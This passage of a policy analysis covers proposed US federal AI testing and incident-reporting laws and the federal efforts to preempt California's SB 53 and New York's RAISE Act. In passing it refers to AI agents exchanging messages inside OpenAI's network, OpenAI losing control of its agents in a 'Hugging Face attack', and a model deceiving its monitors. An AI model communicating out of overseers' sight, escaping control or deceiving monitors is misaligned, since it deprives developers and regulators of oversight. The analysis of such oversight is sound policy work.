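An obvious improvement would be to give a federal institute the states' power to demand information and let its experts test the models. Arnold and Llerena argue that states will often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with AI risks to national security. A federal body could have incident reports read by people who know how to interpret them and have the security clearances to discuss them with intelligence agencies.

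Representative Josh Gottheimer made a similar case in November, arguing that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. His American AI Security Act, introduced with Representative Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about the models' training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment.

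The bill also lets a developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline. That protects companies from indefinite delays, but the quality of the review would depend on the agency's staffing. If five companies submitted models in the same month and the agency could properly test only two, the other three might reach the public without a proper review.

Money therefore matters as much as authority. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for CAISI, slightly more than the UK institute appears to receive. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing role into law and authorise $20 million, the most that House rules permitted. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that this would let the centre do what it does now "a little bit better, and a little bit more". Legal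 status might also help it recruit, because staff would worry less about the next administration closing it.

Other bills would require companies to report incidents to the federal government. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a dangerous system to slow down or stop. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face attack, which helped inspire the bill, began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover it.

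Anthropic's draft federal bill would instead require companies to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and give registered outside evaluators 72 hours to report certain imminent risks. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the department could stop a model's release only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term danger of catastrophic harm. That would prevent a repeat of the improvised decisions of June 2026, though Anthropic has an interest in limiting the government's power to suspend its products.

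None of these proposals had become law by early December. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell released principles for regulation that include federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was also reworking the FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, to expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but they haven't settled on one approach.

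A federal institute would also concentrate power and sensitive information. The Congressional Research Service warns that hackers could target federal systems that hold details of advanced models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Trump's order the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on money from AI developers.

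CAISI's experience in 2026 is a more serious warning. Giving an institute the right to demand models would do little for the public if the White House could still dismiss its director after four days or stop it from publishing. Congress could reduce that risk by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the institute to send its findings to both parties' leaders on the relevant committees, with classified details in a secret annex. It could also require an unclassified summary within a set period, so that suppressing a result would be illegal.

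Evaluators should have the right to test a model before a company uses it widely inside its own systems, because some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened there. They would then need continuing access to logs and the power to test again after the model changed. Testing once before release is simpler and cheaper, but it wouldn't have caught agents exchanging messages inside OpenAI's network in May.

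## Federal attempts to override the state laws

A federal reporting law could replace SB 53 and the RAISE Act or leave them in force. Since mid-2025, members of Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI, at first without proposing a federal reporting duty. By early December 2026, none of these attempts had removed a duty under either law.

| Attempt | Effect on the state reporting duties if it had succeeded | Position in early December 2026 |
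|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | No enforcement for a decade, and no federal duty instead | The Senate removed it |
| Preemption in the 2025 defence bill | No enforcement | Congress left it out |
| Executive order of December 2025 | Possible lawsuits, loss of funding and a federal reporting standard | In force, with no visible effect on either law |
| White House framework of March 2026 | A single national standard, if Congress agreed | Not enacted |
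| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | A three-year suspension, with federal duties instead | Split into 11 bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Permanent replacement by federal duties | In committee, while one sponsor rewrites it |

### Why an executive order is not enough

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law. Congress can do this expressly, by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Federal law can also override a state rule by implication, when a company can't obey both the federal and the state rule, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A federal agency's regulation can have the same effect, but only within the powers Congress has given the agency.

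An executive order instructs federal officials. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts President Trump's order of December 2025 with the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress barred states from regulating airline prices, routes and services. The order could lead to lawsuits or new regulations, but it did not by itself change developers' legal obligations to California.

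Implied preemption also has little basis, because there is no federal reporting duty for the state laws to conflict with. A developer can both let CAISI test a model and send Cal OES a summary. If federal secrecy rules cover some of the test results, both state laws let the developer redact its published documents to comply with federal law.

### The moratorium and the defence bill

The 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. The moratorium failed because of opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

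The Senate's vote mattered a great deal to both laws, though it wasn't about them and neither state's reporting duties existed yet. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act less than three weeks earlier, and Hochul hadn't signed it. Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill eight days after the vote. If the moratorium had passed, he would have been proposing duties that California probably could not enforce until 2035.

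Republicans tried again that autumn. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported on 19 November that they were circulating language to preempt enforcement of state AI laws and hoped to attach it to the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it can carry provisions that would fail on their own. By then Newsom had signed SB 53, and its duties were due to take effect six weeks later. Congress passed the defence act in December without the provision.

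The next defence bill, for fiscal year 2027, was still open to amendment at the start of December 2026. Lau and colleagues describe a push, supported by the leaders of both parties in the House, to add controls on chip exports to China. That dispute is separate from preemption, but a late preemption amendment is possible until Congress votes.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, once it was clear that the defence bill would not deliver preemption. Its text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), objects to "50 discordant" state standards and calls for a minimally burdensome national one. Several of its instructions could affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act:

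- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in a way that violates the First Amendment.
- States with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, and other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
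- Once the list was out, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had 90 days to start considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The order criticises only one state law by name or description, a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. But its instruction about compelled disclosure closely fits SB 53, which consists mostly of disclosure requirements. The order also directs White House advisers to draft a law for Congress that would leave in place state rules on child safety, data centres and the government's own use of AI. These exceptions do not include frontier safety.

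The grant conditions could have been the most effective part. A state that had already passed an offending law could keep its money by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. If California had signed one, SB 53 would have remained law, but developers would have had little reason to worry about penalties. There is no sign that California or New York made such an agreement.

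The broadband programme is worth $42.5 billion, but the order applied only to "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after paying for networks. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order and some of Trump's supporters opposed it.

An FCC standard would have affected the reporting duties most directly. The FCC probably could not issue one, because it regulates communications and Congress has never clearly given it power over AI developers' safety reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a late-November review of the year's main preemption attempts, doesn't mention an FCC standard. If the agency did adopt one, developers would still have a duty to report.

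The Federal Trade Commission went further on 1 July, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The theory is that a state can't force a model to give untruthful answers, because federal law bans deceptive business practices. This theory hardly applies to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which don't tell developers what their models should output. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

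The White House released its legislative framework, a recommendation to Congress, on 20 March 2026. EPIC called it "light on protection", while the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had opposed SB 53, welcomed its urgency. Congress hadn't enacted the framework by December.

### What happened in Colorado and Utah

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the litigation task force on 9 January 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, her memo's grounds for suing included interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations. Senator Ed Markey had already introduced a bill to deny federal funds for carrying out the order.

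The Justice Department's first big case was in Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April to block the state's discrimination law before it took effect, and the department joined the suit two weeks later. The government argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent some kinds of discrimination but exempted efforts to increase diversity (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no comparable provisions, so the department would need a different argument against them.

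Colorado replaced its law before any court ruled on the case. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May, relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC says it removed many safety and testing requirements. Colorado may have had reasons other than the lawsuit to rewrite the law.

The White House went no further than a letter in opposing Utah's HB 286. The bill, introduced by Republican State Representative Doug Fiefia, was much like SB 53. It used the same compute threshold and placed its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, who would have had to publish safety plans. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. On 12 February, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee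 without dissent but then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

Utah is the clearest case of federal pressure affecting compulsory disclosure by frontier developers. The letter had no legal force, but it probably helped stop Utah from collecting incident reports. California and New York, both governed by Democrats, had less reason to care about the president's disapproval. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in June with 69.5% of the vote and plans to introduce the bill again.

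### Could a court strike down the reporting duties?

By early December, nobody appeared to have sued to block SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and the RAISE Act's duties hadn't begun. A developer or the Justice Department could make two main constitutional arguments against the laws.

**Interstate commerce.** Under the Dormant Commerce Clause's Pike test, courts can strike down a law that treats local and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on trade between states clearly outweighs its local benefits. xAI used this test and a broader argument against Colorado's law, objecting that it applied to any AI system affecting even one Coloradan, wherever its developer had built it.

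SB 53 is somewhat exposed to that objection because, unlike the RAISE Act, it has no territorial limit. But *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such cases harder to win. In that case, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. Sending Cal OES a summary every three months is a light burden compared with rebuilding barns across the Midwest. SB 53 also treats a developer in San Francisco the same as one in Texas.

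The First Amendment limits a government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Courts are fairly tolerant of state laws that require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells, but much stricter about laws that require it to express an opinion on a disputed subject.

Recent rulings on California's other disclosure laws are mixed. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that reporting requirements in two of these laws probably violated the First Amendment. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that made social media companies report to the attorney general on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court found that these reports forced companies to take positions on contested political categories. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned reports assessing whether online services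 might expose children to harmful content.

California has had more success defending AB 2013, a law about AI itself that requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused xAI's request to suspend the law, and that in July 2026 the state was urging the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision. The appeal's outcome will matter for SB 53 because the same court would hear a challenge to that law.

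Each reporting channel would face a different degree of risk:

| Disclosure | Mostly fact or opinion? | Risk under the First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages and intended uses of a model | Fact | Low |
| Critical safety incident report | Fact, plus the developer's reasons for thinking the incident qualifies | Low to moderate |
| Frontier AI framework | A description of the company's methods, which it chooses itself | Moderate |
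| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | A judgement about future danger | Highest |

The ratings in the last column are estimates, since no court has considered these duties. Keeping the internal-use summaries confidential would not necessarily protect them from a compelled-speech challenge. The reports in *NetChoice* also went to the attorney general rather than the public, and the court still treated them as speech. California could reply that assessing the risk of weapons and cyberattacks is technical, whereas deciding what content harms children involves moral and political views. It could add that SB 53 requires only a summary of assessments the company has already made. That limit weakens the law but helps its legal defense, because requiring an assessment every quarter would compel more speech.

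SB 53 seems likely to survive a Commerce Clause challenge. Its incident-reporting requirement would probably survive a First Amendment challenge too, but its requirement to submit internal-use summaries is more vulnerable. The few companies entitled to sue may not want to. xAI looks like the most probable plaintiff because it has already sued over the Colorado law and AB 2013, whereas OpenAI is asking California for a stricter law and Anthropic supported SB 53.

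### Accepting a federal rule or losing the state one

Both states can already accept an equivalent federal standard in place of their own incident-reporting rules, but under SB 53 California keeps some control over the substitution. A developer that wants to follow the federal standard instead must tell Cal OES. If it then fails to meet that standard, it also breaks California law, so the attorney general can still seek a penalty. Cal OES must withdraw its approval if the federal standard stops meeting SB 53's conditions, so if a president weakened the standard that far, developers would have to report to California again.

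Express preemption could leave a developer with no duty to report, whereas under SB 53's own clause the developer must always owe a report to someone. If Congress had passed the ten-year moratorium and a developer had later discovered that its model had deceived its monitors, California couldn't have enforced SB 53's duty to report, and there would have been no federal duty.

The main practical difference between the 2025 attempts and the 2026 bills is that the newer bills would replace the state duties with federal ones.

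### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have barred states for three years from adopting or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could still have regulated how people used AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

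The draft would still have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, disclose their risk assessments for new models and hire licensed auditors every six months. IAPP's *A view from DC* found the draft's scope remarkably similar to that of the three state laws. The federal duties and the ban on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Few people on the state side welcomed that expiry date. In a letter of 16 June, a group of 203 lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge other state measures in court. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

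Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to a single committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September the House Science Committee had approved the bills assigned to it, but that none had reached the House floor. The rules on catastrophic risk went into a separate bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with two more sponsors from each party. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws this clause targets.

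California might argue that the word "new" excludes duties already in force since January 2026. The sponsors' summary suggests otherwise, as does the rest of the clause, which forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such requirements. A court would probably side with the sponsors, but they could have avoided the argument by deleting the word.

In return, the federal government would receive more information than either state does now. The table compares the state laws with the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

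| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, or loss of control | Reportable if someone is injured or killed | Reportable without any injury |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 72 hours |
| Contents of incident reports | Four items, though New York can add more | The same kind of items, plus anything required by regulation |
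| Internal-use summaries | To Cal OES or DIGIT | To the Commerce Department |
| Unredacted copies of published documents | Kept by the developer | Sent to the Commerce Department |
| Outside audit | None | Every year for large developers |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, or $3 million for repeats in New York | $1 million for each day a violation continues |
| Ban on false statements | Covers any statement about catastrophic risk | Covers transparency reports, if the developer knew the statement was inaccurate |

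The Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable under this bill, because OpenAI lost control of its agents and the bill doesn't require an injury. The earlier events inside OpenAI's network might have counted too, although the bill doesn't define loss of control. A developer that filed a report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

A state attorney general could still opt in to receive the incident reports and internal-use summaries, and could then sue a developer for violating the federal act. This would improve California's position in one respect, because SB 53 gives its attorney general no express right to see the summaries. However, Cal OES and DIGIT would lose their own reporting channels, and a state's suit would have to pause if the federal government sued over the same violation.

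The bill could leave a serious gap between the state duties and the federal ones. Section 9 has no delayed starting date, so the state duties would apparently end as soon as the bill became law, while the Commerce Department would have 180 days to build its reporting system and developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the president had signed the bill on 15 January 2027, a developer might have had nobody to report an incident to until 14 July. Congress could easily fix this by keeping the state duties in force until the federal ones begin.

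A second gap would be permanent. The ban on state incident-reporting rules covers incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If an efficient model trained with slightly fewer did something alarming, its developer would have no federal duty to report it, and no state could require a report. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them.

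The bill would leave some state powers in place. SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers would probably survive, because Section 9 covers reports by a developer, not by its staff. The bill also exempts laws that apply to businesses generally. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on such laws, so the state could have brought it even if Congress had preempted SB 53.

### From a ceiling to a floor

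On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the preemption clause would become "floor preemption". The federal act would then override only state laws that protected people less than it did. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

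A federal floor would remove the main danger to the state laws, but judges would have to decide what "more protective" means. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than the 72 hours in the July bill, but its ban on false statements is broader. If a court compared the laws as a whole, SB 53 might be preempted because of its longer deadline and lack of audits. If the court compared them one provision at a time, developers would follow the federal deadline and California's rule on false statements. The second approach would preserve more state protection, and Congress could require it by adding one sentence to the bill. Trahan hadn't released the full text by the end of November, so it wasn't yet known which approach she had chosen.

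The July version remains the one before the House until the final wording is public. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action since the bill's referral to committee on the day Obernolte introduced it. He had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

### One national rule or several state ones?

Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, argues that companies operating across the country need one consistent standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he warned at a conference on 1 December that conflicting rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. He estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

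CCIA's estimate has little bearing on SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It covers all state AI laws, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The calculation depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity. Requiring a handful of developers to report on biological weapons risk is unlikely to slow a dentist's or a bank's adoption of AI.

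Schruers' example of a conflict was laws that require websites to check users' ages but limit the personal data they may keep to do so. The frontier laws don't yet conflict in that way. A developer can prepare the same documents for both states by following New York's stricter terms. The extra burden is a second portal, New York's registration and fees, and some legal advice. It doesn't fall on small businesses unless they train frontier models.

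The objection may become stronger. Illinois will require audits, the expert group advising Newsom wants reports within 48 hours, and New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 could cap computing power. If two states licensed different auditors and each refused to accept the other's, a developer could have to pay for the same audit twice. Conflicting limits on computing power would be worse, because a company trains a model once for the whole country.

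The federal government has a better claim to regulate on national security grounds, because state offices lack the security clearances and access to intelligence needed to judge some of these risks. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

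But that argument supports a federal reporting duty and doesn't justify removing the state duties before one exists. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". (Keith attributes the freeze to the FRONTIER Act, but it comes from the June draft, and Section 9 of the Act has no expiry date.) Wiener and Bores, who wrote the California and New York laws, similarly accept that Congress could set a strong national standard but object to blocking states until it does.

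EPIC's director, Alan Butler, suggested at the same conference that Congress match the strongest protections that states have passed and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. Developers would then have a largely uniform but demanding standard. An industry group that accepts uniformity only when the standard is weak is mainly objecting to the duties themselves.

California accepts part of the case for uniform rules. SB 53 bars the state's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but it imposes statewide duties in their place, and those duties are already in effect.

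### "Reverse federalism" and election spending

OpenAI has promoted another way to get uniform rules, which it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that become the model for a national standard. This is more predictable for a company than fighting 50 legislatures, and it may keep the common standard close to the lightest law already in force. New York's governor did try to replace the whole RAISE Act with California's text.

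Something like reverse federalism has happened, with states shaping the federal standard, although that standard has not stayed light. The FRONTIER Act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk with few changes. Its 72-hour deadline, "reasonable belief" test and register of developers all resemble New York's. IAPP traces the audits in the June draft to Illinois. Each state's additions therefore had a chance to become national requirements, which would have been much less likely if Congress had frozen state legislation in 2025.

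Parts of the industry have also tried to influence who writes these laws. In November 2025, the political committee Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress, as its first target, citing the RAISE Act. The committee's funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hochul still signed the act a month later. The committee's opposition to Bores may have discouraged legislators elsewhere from sponsoring similar bills, but such an effect is very hard to measure.

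The November 2026 elections made simple preemption less likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Trump can still veto a bill that protects stronger state laws, and Democrats don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. The FRONTIER Act expires with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect. If it doesn't pass before then, Trahan will have to reintroduce it.
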